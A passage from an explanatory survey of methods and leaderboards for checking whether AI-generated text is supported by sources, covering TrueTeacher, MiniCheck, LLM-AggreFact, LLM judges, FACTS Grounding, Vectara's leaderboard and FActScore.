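| Falsesum + ANLI | 87.8 | 75.4 | 80.8 |
| TrueTeacher + ANLI | 87.9 | 86.0 | 86.4 |

Falsesum did as well as TrueTeacher on familiar sources but scored almost ten points below plain ANLI on the BBC articles. TrueTeacher was the only method that improved on ANLI there, and by only one point. The comparison also somewhat favours TrueTeacher because its summarizers were trained on BBC summaries, so the student had already seen that style of summary, though not the articles.

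Altered text is less useful for training partly because the alteration often fails to make the summary false. In one example, the source article described a 22-ton firetruck that nearly disappeared into a "water-logged sinkhole" in Los Angeles. Falsesum produced "Los Angeles firetruck nearly swallowed by water", which the article arguably supports, and labelled it inconsistent. FactEdit changed "responding to flooding call" to "responding rescue", which is ungrammatical more than false. A model trained on such examples can learn to spot clumsy editing. A real summarizer wrote that a firefighter had rescued a sunken truck, "causing extensive flooding". That summary is fluent but gets the events wrong in a way that no swapping rule would produce.

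Correct labels and realistic errors contributed about equally. Relabelling Falsesum's altered summaries with the teacher model raised ROC-AUC from 80.8 to 85.3. TrueTeacher's summaries, with enough labels flipped at random to match Falsesum's estimated accuracy, gave 85.5. Correct labels and realistic errors together gave 86.4. Someone who already has altered summaries could therefore get most of the gain by relabelling them.

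The method also works outside English, since the teacher model can process many languages. The team generated 25,000 examples in each of English, French, Spanish and German and tested a multilingual student model in 45 languages. Its performance improved in 35 of them, including some not in the new data, and overall ROC-AUC rose from 71.6 to 75.3. Training on the same number of examples in English alone improved performance in 32 languages. Each language had only 70 test examples on average, so the result for any one language is uncertain, but the overall gain is clearer.

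### How a student can beat its teacher

A model trained on another model's labels can end up more accurate than the model that produced them. If the teacher makes some errors at random, it will wrongly accept some summaries and wrongly reject similar ones, and a student that fits a general pattern to a million examples will mostly average these errors out. The flipped-label test is consistent with this explanation, because adding random errors to the labels lowered the student's score by less than one point.

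Gekhman's team also suggests that the student does better because it has only one task and because it trains on the kind of articles that appear in the test. The scores for each dataset support the second reason. The student beat the teacher by 4.8 and 4.2 points on the two datasets made from CNN and Daily Mail articles, but by only 2.1 and 1.3 on the two made from BBC articles. Much of its advantage probably comes from training on similar articles and would shrink on contracts or medical notes.

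Averaging can't remove the teacher's systematic mistakes. Ten researchers checked 100 of the teacher's labels, 50 "consistent" and 50 "inconsistent", and found 89 correct. Ten of the 11 mistakes were inconsistent summaries that the teacher had labeled consistent. If those rates hold for the full dataset, about 180,000 of the 908,000 "consistent" labels are wrong, against fewer than 10,000 of the 476,000 "inconsistent" ones. The sample is small, but it suggests that the teacher is lenient, and nothing in the labels separates that leniency from the rules the student is supposed to learn. ROC-AUC would not reveal a general leniency, since it depends only on the order of the scores. It would fall only if the student were more lenient about some kinds of error than others.

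### MiniCheck: support spread over several sentences

TrueTeacher's student model is still large, and its training examples are all news summaries. In *MiniCheck* (2024), Tang, Laban and Durrett aimed for a much smaller checker that would also work on answers to questions, dialogue and search results. They thought existing checkers overlooked some of the facts in a claim and struggled when the support for a fact was spread over several sentences.

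In the team's example, a model summarizes an interview by writing that some airlines call weather and labour problems uncontrollable "but experts disagree". The expert in the interview says that the airlines can control labour problems, but also says "Weather, I understand", so the claim is wrong about weather. To notice the error, a checker has to consider weather and labour separately and combine several remarks from the interview.

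Tang's team built training examples that require this kind of reading. One procedure starts from a claim that a person wrote:

1. A model splits the claim into single facts.
2. For each fact, GPT-4 writes two sentences that support it only in combination. For "Ana is older than Ben", these could be "Ana was born in 1980" and "Ben was born in 1985".
3. GPT-4 writes a document that includes all the sentences but doesn't state the conclusions. This document supports the claim.
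4. GPT-4 writes the document again with one sentence missing, for example Ben's year of birth. After GPT-4 checks that the remaining material does not imply the fact, this version becomes an unsupported example.
5. The team pairs both documents with shorter claims made from subsets of the facts.

The same claim therefore appears with two similar documents and opposite labels, so a model can't succeed by matching topics or judging whether the claim sounds plausible. The other procedure starts from real documents so that the training text isn't too artificial. GPT-4 summarizes each third of a document in one sentence. The team then removes sentences from that third one at a time, or substitutes another part of the document, and GPT-4 labels which facts still have support.

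These procedures produced only 14,000 examples, and the team added 21,000 from ANLI. A Flan-T5 model with 770 million parameters, trained on both sets, reached an average balanced accuracy of 74.7% on ten datasets, against 75.3% for GPT-4. Checking the roughly 13,000 test claims cost $0.24 with the small model and $107 with GPT-4. The same Flan-T5 trained on ANLI alone got 61.4%, and an entailment model with 11 billion parameters got 61.0%. AlignScore, the best earlier specialised checker, had trained on 4.7 million examples and got 70.4%. Adding the 14,000 new examples to its training raised this to 72.7%. For this task, the content of the training examples mattered more than their number or the model's size.

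Later teams have trained small checkers to explain their answers. In *HalluGuard*, Bergeron, Buhnila and colleagues (2025) trained a four-billion-parameter model to reason about a claim and cite the relevant passage. This raised its score on the benchmark described below from 73.8% to 75.7%, about the same as GPT-4o's. *ThinknCheck* (2026) describes a one-billion-parameter checker that also reasons before it answers, but its developers trained it on a version of that benchmark.

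Tests built from artificial errors can still overstate a small model's advantage on real ones. In *InFi-Check*, Bai, Si and colleagues (2026) had language models plant specific kinds of error in accurate summaries, such as a reversed cause or a forecast stated as fact, and trained small models to detect them. On a test set built in the same way, where a checker must name the type of error, their better model scored 92% and GPT-5 scored 49%. On FRANK, a collection of errors that real summarizers made, it led GPT-5 by less than one point on a simpler yes-or-no version of the task.

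### The LLM-AggreFact benchmark

The ten datasets in the MiniCheck test became a public benchmark, LLM-AggreFact. Its maintainers later added an eleventh dataset, RAGTruth, according to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*. The test set now has 29,320 human-labeled claims, and contradicted and unsupported claims count as one class.

The leading checker in 2024, a seven-billion-parameter version of MiniCheck from Bespoke Labs, averaged 77.4%. *GauntletScore* (Hobbs and Hinson, 2026) reports that the highest average on the leaderboard on 15 November 2026 was 79.45%, for Bespoke Labs' nimble-v4-max.

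| Dataset | Claims come from | Test claims | MiniCheck-7B | nimble-v4-max |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | text written from supplied documents | 16,371 | 84.0 | 90.5 |
| ExpertQA | answers to experts' questions | 3,702 | 59.2 | 60.4 |
| LFQA | long answers to questions | 1,911 | 86.7 | 89.0 |
| REVEAL | steps in chains of reasoning | 1,710 | 88.0 | 89.0 |
| FactCheck-GPT | single facts from model answers | 1,566 | 77.7 | 80.2 |
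| ClaimVerify | AI search engines' answers | 1,088 | 75.3 | 75.9 |
| TofuEval-MeetB | summaries of meetings | 772 | 78.3 | 82.4 |
| TofuEval-MediaS | summaries of interviews | 726 | 76.0 | 73.3 |
| AggreFact-CNN | news summaries of several sentences | 558 | 65.5 | 67.6 |
| AggreFact-XSum | one-sentence news summaries | 558 | 77.8 | 78.6 |
| WiCE | Wikipedia sentences with citations | 358 | 83.0 | 87.1 |
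| Average | | 29,320 | 77.4 | 79.5 |

Every dataset counts equally in the average, so a few claims in a small dataset can have a large effect. AggreFact-CNN has only 57 unsupported claims, so catching one more raises the share caught by 1.75 points, the dataset's balanced accuracy by half that, and the overall average by 0.08 points. Catching one more unsupported claim in RAGTruth raises the overall average by about 0.004 points.

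Hobbs and Hinson, whose company sells the GauntletScore system, report that it averages 79.51%. Its lead over nimble-v4-max is 0.06 percentage points, less than the average would change if the system's answer on one AggreFact-CNN claim went from right to wrong, and they describe the two systems as statistically indistinguishable. Their 95% interval runs from 78.5% to 80.5%, which includes the top four entries on the leaderboard. The test labels are also public, so any recent model may have seen them in training.

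### Decision models

The top five places in November 2026 all belonged to *decision models*, a type of system that several companies released that year. A decision model answers a question that has a fixed set of possible answers by giving each a probability, and writes no text. The five are Nimble, Cloudflare's Clef, Perplexity's Decider, TypeSafe's Jev and Liquid AI's d1-ultra. They are general tools that can route requests or apply a policy as well as do grounded fact-checking.

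At least three of the five models have 27 billion parameters, so part of their lead over MiniCheck-7B may come from size. The 9-billion-parameter version of Nimble averages 77.8%, only 0.4 percentage points above the older MiniCheck-7B.

Hobbs and Hinson used two unnamed commercial decision models as components of GauntletScore and also scored each one alone. The models averaged 77.9% and 77.3% in balanced accuracy, but both were strongly biased towards acceptance. Each kept about 89% of supported claims but caught only about 67% of unsupported ones. On a sample of 2,992 claims, a general frontier model had nearly the same balanced accuracy, but it kept 80% of supported claims and caught 80% of unsupported ones. *Jev-as-a-Judge for RAG Claim Verification* (2026), by Do Rosario and Atef, likewise found that a decision model and a frontier model tied in accuracy but made different errors.

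The balance between missed errors and false alarms depends partly on the cut-off. Hobbs and Hinson counted a probability of 0.5 or more as "supported". A user more worried about missed errors could require 0.8, but that would produce more false alarms, which are already common. On RAGTruth, where 8% of claims are unsupported, the better of the two decision models caught about 1,000 of the 1,269 unsupported claims and wrongly flagged about 1,100 supported ones. More than half of its flags were wrong, even though its balanced accuracy was 86%.

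Agreement between the two models was more informative. Both found the claim supported with high confidence in 5,911 cases, a fifth of the test set, and they were right 98.7% of the time. Accepting every claim would have been right about 78% of the time. A company could accept the claims both models support automatically and spend money or human attention on the rest. GauntletScore does something similar by calling a slower third model for the remaining four-fifths.

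### Why scores have risen slowly

On the original ten datasets, GPT-4 averaged 75.3% in 2024 and nimble-v4-max averages 78.3%. Language models improved far more at most other tasks in the same period. Possible explanations are that the remaining cases are hard, many labels are wrong, or the checkers lack context that the annotators had. The evidence suggests that the mix of these causes differs by dataset.

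AggreFact-CNN is a good example of a dataset that is hard in itself. Its typical error is one wrong detail in an otherwise accurate summary of several sentences, and the better of Hobbs and Hinson's two decision models caught only 21 of the 57 unsupported summaries. GauntletScore caught 33, often because it read the summary one sentence at a time, and scored 76.5%, compared with 64% to 68% for the five leading decision models. Its interval is wide (70% to 83%), but label errors alone can't explain the low scores if reading the summary differently raises them this much. Reading sentence by sentence is much the same remedy that SummaC used in 2021, and the documentation for Bespoke Labs' *Llama-3.1-Bespoke-MiniCheck-7B* also advises users to split the claim into sentences. The document can stay whole up to 32,000 tokens, so modern checkers seem to handle long sources better than long claims.

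Wrong labels limit scores more generally. Honovich's team reread 80 cases that its three best methods all got wrong and found that 35 were mislabelled. In a random sample of 100, only 10 labels were wrong. As checkers improve, wrong labels will account for a growing share of their apparent errors. The clean-up by Seo and colleagues also raised checkers' scores, though their choice of items probably exaggerates the effect. But the best checker scores over 90% on RAGTruth, so wrong labels can't keep scores low on every dataset.

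ExpertQA has the most unusual results of the eleven. Guessing gives a balanced accuracy of 50%, GPT-4 scored 59.2% in 2024, and the leading systems of November 2026 score between 59.0% and 60.6%. Random labeling errors could explain much of the shortfall, because only a fifth of the claims are labeled "unsupported". If 10% of all labels were wrong at random, about 325 of the 731 "unsupported" labels would belong to supported claims. A checker that was correct 90% of the time on both classes would then appear to catch only 54% of unsupported claims, and its measured balanced accuracy would be about 72%.

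That checker would still keep 89% of the claims labelled "supported", since random mistakes barely affect the larger class. The two decision models kept only 70% and 63%, their lowest figures on any dataset, so something other than random noise must be making them reject claims the annotators accepted. The annotators may have used expert knowledge to fill gaps in the source, or the supplied text may omit something they saw.

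Vague claims are a less likely cause of the low scores on ExpertQA. Tang's team had GPT-4 rewrite claims so that they made sense on their own, for example by replacing "it" with a name. This changed 47% of the claims in ExpertQA and 57% of those in LFQA, but GPT-4's average as a checker stayed at 75.3% and MiniCheck's fell slightly. Checkers also do very well on LFQA, where more of the claims needed rewriting. To find the cause, someone with the relevant expertise would have to reread the ExpertQA claims that annotators accepted but several checkers reject, and mark the sentence in the source that supports each one. If many of these claims have no supporting sentence, a checker that scores above 60% may only be learning to copy the annotators' assumptions.

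## Language models as judges, and the leaderboards built on them

A general language model can also compare a text with its source without task-specific training. The evaluator prompts the model, called a *judge*, with the source, the text to check and an instruction, such as to decide whether the source supports every claim in the text. Depending on the prompt, the judge returns a yes-or-no label, a score on a scale such as 1 to 5, or a ranking of several answers, often with a written explanation. Judges are convenient because a new task needs only a new prompt, but their verdicts can depend on facts and biases learned in training as well as on the source. Given the Eiffel passage, for example, a judge may accept the claim about Paris because that fact was common in its training data.

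The way a prompt presents the text also matters. Tamber, Bao and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, tried three prompts on four collections of human-labelled summaries. (RAG, or retrieval-augmented generation, means writing from documents that a search has supplied.) One prompt lists the claims in a summary and asks about each of them. The other two present the whole summary and ask for either a verdict in a fixed format or some reasoning followed by a verdict. These are the average balanced accuracies:

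| Judge | List of claims | Whole summary, fixed format | Whole summary, reasoning first |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 73.0 | 76.6 | 77.4 |
| o3-mini | 72.1 | 75.0 | 76.2 |
| Llama-3.3 70B | 72.3 | 74.4 | 73.2 |
| Qwen-2.5 72B | 70.8 | 67.4 | 75.3 |
| Qwen-2.5 7B | 65.4 | 60.9 | 65.7 |
| Llama-3.1 8B | 67.8 | 58.6 | 58.2 |

GPT-4o and o3-mini did better judging a whole summary than separate claims, while Llama-3.1 8B did more than nine points worse. Splitting a text into claims seems to help mainly the weaker models, which may lose track of details in a longer text. MiniCheck, a seven-billion-parameter model trained for the task, averaged 73.5% on whole summaries, only about four points below the best prompted judge, a much larger model.

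Judges have more trouble with the records of AI agents, which are models that plan a task and carry it out using tools such as search engines. In *From Twisted Facts to Rogue Agents*, Qiu, Liu and colleagues (2026) had language models plant errors in real agent records, for example by misreporting what a tool had returned. The best of 14 models was 72% accurate on English records and 65% on Chinese ones, compared with about 50% for guessing. The team also planted factual errors in ordinary passages, which the judges had to check using their own knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro was about 84% accurate on these passages, but most of the other models scored between 50% and 70%.

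### FACTS Grounding

Google DeepMind's *FACTS Grounding* (2024) is a benchmark and public leaderboard that uses judges to score long responses. It works as follows:

1. Human raters wrote 1,719 tasks. Each has a document of up to 32,000 tokens (about 20,000 words), an instruction to use only that document, and a request for an answer, a summary or a rewritten version. The documents cover medicine, law, technology, finance and retail. None of the tasks should require creativity, mathematics or complex reasoning.
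2. The model under test writes a response to each task.
3. Each judge labels every response as grounded or not. A single ungrounded claim fails the whole response, however long it is.
4. Each judge also decides whether the response adequately addresses the request. If it does not, it fails even if every word is grounded.
5. Each judge's score is the percentage of responses that pass both checks, and the leaderboard reports the average of the judges' scores.

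Google DeepMind keeps half of the tasks secret so that developers cannot train their models on them.

Without step 4, a model could get a high score by writing almost nothing. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a user who asks why a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and is told that the company faced challenges. The user learns nothing from this reply, even though the company's financial report supports it.

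The original judges were Gemini 1.5 Pro, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Google DeepMind chose models from three developers in case a judge favoured responses from its own model family. It averages their scores instead of taking a vote, so if two judges disagree about a response, it counts as half a pass.

Version 2 has the same tasks but only two judges, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5, with a slightly different prompt. When Google DeepMind (2025) published the first version 2 scores on 9 December 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro led with 74.2%, followed by Gemini 2.5 Flash (69.9%), GPT-5 (69.6%) and Gemini 3 Pro (69.0%). Claude 4.5 Opus got 62.1%, and o4-mini came last with 29.3%. In March 2026, GPT-5.2 was first with 76.17%, according to The Aggregate Digest. All these scores predate Gemini 4 and the other models of late 2026.

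### How the judges' errors change a score

Cheng's team chose the version 2 judges by comparing several models' ratings with human ratings of 320 responses. People had rated 252 responses grounded and 68 ungrounded. The counts below follow from the team's published precision and recall.

| Judge | Prompt | Ungrounded responses caught (of 68) | Grounded responses wrongly failed (of 252) | F1, ungrounded class | Macro-F1 |
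|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | version 2 | 33 | 42 | 46.2 | 65.3 |
| GPT-5 | version 2 | 46 | 69 | 50.3 | 65.2 |
| GPT-5 | version 1 | 19 | 18 | 36.2 | 61.8 |
| GPT-4o | version 1 | 20 | 29 | 34.2 | 59.7 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | version 1 | 10 | 3 | 24.7 | 56.9 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | version 1 | 19 | 54 | 27.0 | 53.2 |

The version 2 judges were the best of those tested, but more than half of the responses they failed were ones people had rated as grounded. A judge that passed every response would have agreed with the human ratings 79% of the time, compared with 76% for Gemini 2.5 Flash and 72% for GPT-5. Some of these apparent errors may be the raters' own, since the study of averaging bias found that people tend to be lenient when they label whole texts.

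These error rates compress the differences between models. Let *g* be the share of a model's responses that are really grounded. Averaged over the two judges, 78% of grounded responses pass, and so do 42% of ungrounded ones. Ignoring disqualifications, the expected score is therefore

score = 0.78*g* + 0.42(1 − *g*) = 0.42 + 0.36*g*.

A perfect model would score 78%, and a model that never wrote a grounded response would score 42%, so a real difference of ten points between two models would appear as 3.6 points. On these figures, the leading score of 76.17% is already close to the maximum, though 68 ungrounded responses are too few to estimate the error rates precisely. For instance, the share of ungrounded responses that Gemini 2.5 Flash catches could plausibly be anywhere between 37% and 60%. The leaderboard's margins of error, mostly about two points, are what the limited number of tasks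 alone would produce, so they don't seem to cover mistakes by the judges.

The formula also fails for some models. o3 (36.2%) and o4-mini (29.3%) score below 42%, which should be impossible if the judges made the same errors on every model's responses and disqualified no responses. Either these two models gave many evasive answers or the judges were stricter with their responses than with those in the validation set. The formula therefore can't be used to calculate a model's true groundedness from its score.

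Changing the judges can also make it look as if the models have changed. With the version 1 prompt, the three original judges would have passed an average of 86% of the 320 responses. The version 2 judges would have passed 70% of the same responses. LLM Stats' *FACTS Grounding* lists a score of 87.8% for a June 2025 preview of Gemini 2.5 Pro, presumably from the original judges, while the released model scored 74.2% in version 2. Most of that drop probably comes from the stricter judges.

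### Rewording the prompt

The validation table also shows the effect of changing only the prompt, with the same judge and responses. With the version 1 prompt, GPT-5 caught 19 ungrounded responses and wrongly failed 18 grounded ones. With the slightly modified version 2 prompt, it caught 46 and wrongly failed 69. Cheng's team was looking for a prompt that worked better, so the wording may have changed the standard that GPT-5 applied.

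Subasic, Levert and colleagues (2026), in *Prompt Lottery in LLM-as-a-Judge*, tested prompt rewordings that should not affect a judge's verdict, such as asking whether a response is "clear and easy to comprehend" instead of "understandable". They took an existing prompt for each kind of judgment, had a language model write four paraphrases, and asked people to confirm that these described the same task. They then ran all five prompts on five judges and 12 datasets, and measured how well each judge's verdicts agreed across the wordings.

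When the judge ran repeatedly on an identical prompt with almost no randomness, Fleiss's kappa across runs was 0.89. With reworded prompts, kappa averaged 0.40, and no wording was consistently best. Ten human annotators who worked from the same reworded instructions reached 0.80, so the wording affected the models much more than it affected people.

Groundedness was the most stable of the eight kinds of judgment, with an average kappa of 0.69, probably because checking a text against evidence leaves less room for interpretation. Kappa was 0.47 for correctness, judged against a known answer, and 0.26 for the overall quality of a dialogue response. But for groundedness it was only 0.55 with GPT-4o and 0.57 with Llama 3.3, compared with 0.90 with Kimi-K2.5. These tests used answers to questions and a five-point scale, so the effect on a yes-or-no verdict about a long response may be larger or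 smaller.

To make verdicts more stable, the team runs five wordings of the prompt and combines the results, which takes five times as much compute as a single prompt. A selective version achieved 86% of the stability gain with about twice the compute of a single prompt. The combined verdicts are not necessarily more accurate.

### Do judges favour their own family?

A judge that gives high marks to its own family's answers may be biased, or the answers may be good. *Who Judges Matters* reviews earlier evidence that simple score differences mix the two, so researchers compare a judge's verdicts with those of other judges or of people on the same answers. (*Who Judges Matters* (2026) also excludes each judge's own output, to separate a preference for relatives from a preference for itself.)

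The largest effect comes from medicine. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), eight judges ranked medical answers that weren't labelled with the model that wrote them. On average, they ranked answers from their own model family 1.27 positions higher than judges from other families did. Seven of the eight still favoured their own answers when the prompt listed no scoring criteria. The family average includes each judge's own answers, so most of the effect could be a preference for those answers rather than for answers from related models.

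*PRIMEAPE* (2026) uses human labels as the baseline, which controls for quality better. For each judge and a related model, it measures how much more the judge preferred that model's responses than people did, then subtracts the same measure for six unrelated judges. The difference was positive for most pairs. Most of the twelve judges also preferred longer responses more than people did, which could affect any leaderboard where models write responses of different lengths.

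Other tests found that judges had little or no preference for models from their own family. In *Generating Constructive Feedback on Stories via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a Gemma judge raised the win rate of a smaller Gemma model by 3.8 percentage points relative to the other judges, and a Llama judge raised a Llama model's by 2.6 points, but a Qwen judge lowered a Qwen model's by 2.8 points. *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge* (2026) corrects for human scores and the scores of unrelated judges, and finds no significant effect for any of three families. The largest effect was 0.035 standard deviations. The bias therefore seems to affect some judges and tasks but not all. These results mostly concern the quality of answers, and a familiar style may have less influence on a judge that has to compare claims with a document.

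Averaging judges from different families reduces such a bias without removing it. If Gemini 2.5 Flash gave Google's models ten extra points and GPT-5 gave them none, their FACTS scores would still rise by five. Anthropic's models would not benefit in this way, because version 2 no longer has a Claude judge.

Several judges are not always more accurate than one. On a sample of LLM-AggreFact claims, Hobbs and Hinson found no significant difference between their three-model system (80.0%) and its strongest member alone (79.6%). They also describe RAIM, a panel of ten small judges that scored about 2.9 points below a single frontier model, at roughly 1/64 of the price. For a FACTS test with short factual questions and known answers, Cheng's team found that Gemini 2.5 Pro alone ranked models the same way as a mixed panel, and used it as the only judge.

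### FaithJudge: showing the judge human labels

Judges do much better when they can see the errors that people found in other summaries of the same article. Tamber's team built a method called FaithJudge using a version of FaithBench, the collection of hard summaries, that has 75 articles and ten summaries of each. To check one summary, the judge reads the article and the other nine summaries. For each phrase that annotators marked in those nine, it also gets the label and the related parts of the article.

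With o3-mini as the judge, balanced accuracy rose from 68.8% under the best ordinary prompt to 84.0%. GPT-4o improved from 65.9% to 79.5%. Llama-3.1 8B did not improve (60.9% and 60.8%), so a judge apparently has to be fairly capable to use the labels. A majority vote among three or four judges reached at most 80.7%, less than o3-mini alone.

The 84.0% applies only to summaries with a clear label. FaithJudge caught 322 of the 396 summaries with unwanted hallucinations and wrongly flagged 27 of the 203 consistent ones. The test left out 151 summaries, a fifth of the collection, that annotators had labelled benign or questionable. FaithJudge flagged 34 of the 84 benign summaries, whose additions were supported by world knowledge, and 38 of the 67 questionable ones. A model that often adds true background information will therefore get a higher hallucination rate.

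The labels probably help because different models tend to misread the same passages. Relying on them also limits the method to articles that people have already annotated. That works for a leaderboard, where every model summarises the same articles, but not for a company checking answers about a new contract.

### Vectara's leaderboard

Vectara's main leaderboard uses a trained checker instead of a prompted judge. Vectara relaunched it in late 2025 with more than 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, about half of them technically complex. The old version had 1,000 articles with a median length of about 217 words, and the leading models had become hard to tell apart on it.

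The model under test receives an article and has to summarise it in at most a fifth of its length, using only what the article contains and making no inferences. Vectara's checker, HHEM, takes the article and the summary and returns a score between 0 and 1. A summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination, meaning that it departs from the article, and the hallucination rate is the share of summaries that do. If a model declines to summarise an article, Vectara leaves that article out of the rate and reports the share of articles answered separately.

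At the relaunch, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro's rate was 13.6%, and several other models that reason before answering, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, were above 10%. Rates were higher for longer and more complex articles. Hobbs and Hinson report that on 22 October 2026 the rates for the newest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI ranged from 6.5% to 19.2%. Newer models did not always have lower rates. Gemini 4 Argon's rate was 12.1%, compared with 7.0% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, had a rate of 5.6%, lower than all four of the newest models.

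When hallucinations are this rare, false alarms can greatly affect the ranking. Suppose a checker catches 80% of bad summaries. Model A has a true hallucination rate of 2%, and the checker wrongly flags 4% of its good summaries. Model B has a true rate of 1%, but it paraphrases more freely, and the checker wrongly flags 6% of its good summaries. The measured rates are 5.5% for A and 6.7% for B, so A ranks higher even though it is the worse model. In Tamber's tests, a free version of HHEM had a balanced accuracy of 64% to 77% on three collections of ordinary summaries. The leaderboard uses a commercial version, which may be more accurate.

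### Why the leaderboards disagree

GPT-4.1 beats Gemini 2.5 Pro on Vectara's leaderboard but is far behind it on FACTS Grounding. The FaithJudge leaderboard, which Vectara also runs, gives the same order as FACTS, according to the *EMNLP 2025 FaithJudge Poster* (2025).

| Model | Vectara, summaries flagged | FaithJudge, responses flagged | FACTS version 2, responses passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 5.6% (October 2026) | 11.9% | 45.6% |
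| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 7.0% (October 2026) | 6.7% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5 | over 10% (late 2025) | not listed | 69.6% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 13.6% (late 2025) | not listed | 69.0% |

Chance is an unlikely explanation. With about 7,700 articles, the difference on Vectara's leaderboard is about 108 summaries, more than three times the standard error. The poster's percentages all fit a test of 511 responses, which would mean 61 flagged responses for GPT-4.1 and 34 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

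Vectara and FACTS both give one verdict per text, so the unit of scoring explains little of the difference between their rankings. If a model gets each claim wrong with probability *p*, independently of the others, a text with *n* claims is fully grounded with probability (1 − *p*)ⁿ. With 30 claims, error rates of 1% and 2.6% per claim would give pass rates of 74% and 45%, close to the FACTS scores of Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4.1. With five claims, the same error rates would give failure rates of only 5% and 12%. Length can explain why FACTS scores look so much worse than Vectara's, but with equal numbers of claims the better model stays ahead on both. For length alone to reverse the order, GPT-4.1 would have to write about 2.6 times as many claims as Gemini on FACTS but a fifth fewer on Vectara's articles.

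The two leaderboards also treat unhelpful responses differently. FACTS counts them as failures, whereas Vectara leaves refusals out of its hallucination rate. If GPT-4.1's answers were as well grounded as Gemini's, FACTS would have to disqualify about 39% of them as unhelpful to produce GPT-4.1's score, even if it disqualified none of Gemini's. That would be a lot of evasive answers for a model given the document. On Vectara's leaderboard, a few refusals could be enough to change the order. In the extreme case where a model declined 5% of the articles and would have hallucinated on all of them, a reported rate of 5.6% would have been 10.3% if the model had answered every article.

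Checker errors are a more likely cause of part of the disagreement. Slightly different false alarm rates could produce a 1.4-point difference on Vectara's leaderboard, as in the example of models A and B. The difference on FACTS is too large to reflect grounding alone. According to the formula above, scores of 74.2% and 45.6% would mean that about 90% of Gemini's responses were grounded and only 10% of GPT-4.1's. The second figure is hard to believe, so disqualifications or harsher treatment by the judges must account for some of the difference. A preference among judges for models from their own developer can't easily explain it, because one of the judges, GPT-5, comes from the same developer as GPT-4.1. The Gemini judge alone would have to favour Gemini by 57 points to produce the whole difference.

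GPT-5's results make it harder to attribute Vectara's ranking to a few false alarms. Its hallucination rate there is at least 4.4 points higher than GPT-4.1's, a difference of about 340 summaries, yet its FACTS score is 24 points higher. GPT-5 is also one of the FACTS judges, which may have raised its score, but the gap is large enough that the difference between the tasks probably matters too. Vectara tests only summaries and forbids inference, so a model does better by staying close to the article's wording. FACTS also includes users' questions, many of which require the model to find scattered facts and explain them, so a model could do well on one test and poorly on the other.

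FaithJudge includes both summaries and answers to questions, so its combined rate can't separate the effect of the task from that of the checker. A direct test would run HHEM on the FACTS responses and the FACTS judges on Vectara's summaries, and have people label the texts on which the checkers disagree. The difference between the two leaderboards' rankings would come from the checkers if each one ranked the models in the same order on both sets of texts, and from the tasks if the order changed with the texts.

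## Splitting an answer into claims and searching for evidence

A user who asks a chatbot for a biography usually supplies no document, so the checker has to find a source to compare the answer with. A long answer may need several sources. Most methods therefore split the answer into claims and look up each claim separately.

Suppose a model writes this about Gustave Eiffel: "He was born in Dijon in 1832 and founded the company that built the Eiffel Tower, a breathtaking structure that opened in 1899." A typical pipeline handles the sentence in six steps:

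1. *Split it.* A language model lists the pieces: he was born in Dijon; he was born in 1832; he founded the company that built the Eiffel Tower; the structure is breathtaking; it opened in 1899.
2. *Make each claim understandable alone.* "He" becomes "Gustave Eiffel", and "it" becomes "the Eiffel Tower".
3. *Drop what nobody can check.* "Breathtaking" is an opinion, so four claims remain.
4. *Retrieve evidence.* The pipeline looks for passages in Wikipedia or sends a query to a search engine.
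5. *Give a verdict.* A checker compares each claim with the passages, as it would with any supplied document. The first three claims pass, and the date fails.
6. *Aggregate.* Three of the four claims have support, so the sentence scores 75%. This share is called *factual precision*.

Small choices change the score. If the opinion stays in the list and fails, the score is 3/5, or 60%. If the splitter keeps "born in Dijon in 1832" as one claim, the score is 2/3, or 67%.

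### FActScore: checking biographies against Wikipedia

Min, Krishna and colleagues (2023), in *FActScore*, defined the best-known version of this score. If *A* is the list of claims in an answer *y*, and *C* is the source, then

f(y) = (1/|A|) × Σ 1[C supports a], summed over every claim a in A.

The bracket equals 1 if the source supports the claim and 0 otherwise. A model's FActScore is the average of f(y) over the questions it doesn't refuse to answer. FActScore evaluates claims instead of sentences because 40% of ChatGPT's sentences mixed supported and unsupported information.

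The definition assumes that support is never debatable, that all claims matter equally and that the source does not conflict with itself. Min's team chose biographies and Wikipedia because these assumptions roughly hold there. Strictly speaking, the score measures how well Wikipedia supports the claims, not whether they are true.

For the human version, three systems wrote biographies of 183 people. Annotators corrected a model's list of the claims in each biography, and other annotators checked each claim, at a cost of about $4 per biography. Two annotators labelled each claim in a tenth of the data, and they agreed on 88% to 96% of those claims, depending on the system. ChatGPT's score fell from 80% for the best-known people to 16% for the most obscure.

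Perplexity scored only 71.5%, even though it could search the web. This is partly because the published scores count irrelevant claims as failures, and about 16% of Perplexity's claims were irrelevant to the person, often because it had copied unrelated search results. Excluding irrelevant claims, its score would have been about 85%.

The automatic version retrieves Wikipedia passages for each claim and asks a language model whether the claim is true. One variant also tests how probable the words of the claim are, and accepts the claim only if it passes both tests. These are the scores from people and from three of the automatic methods:

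| Who or what checks the claims | InstructGPT | ChatGPT | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| ChatGPT without passages | 82.1% | 90.1% | 74.8% |
| ChatGPT with passages | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| LLaMA 7B with passages and the word test | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |

The paper reports an error below 2%, but only if one picks the best method for each system. LLaMA with the word test was very close for InstructGPT and ChatGPT but almost ten points too low for Perplexity. Someone scoring a new model would not know which method to trust without new human labels, so Min's team recommends reporting both of its leading methods.

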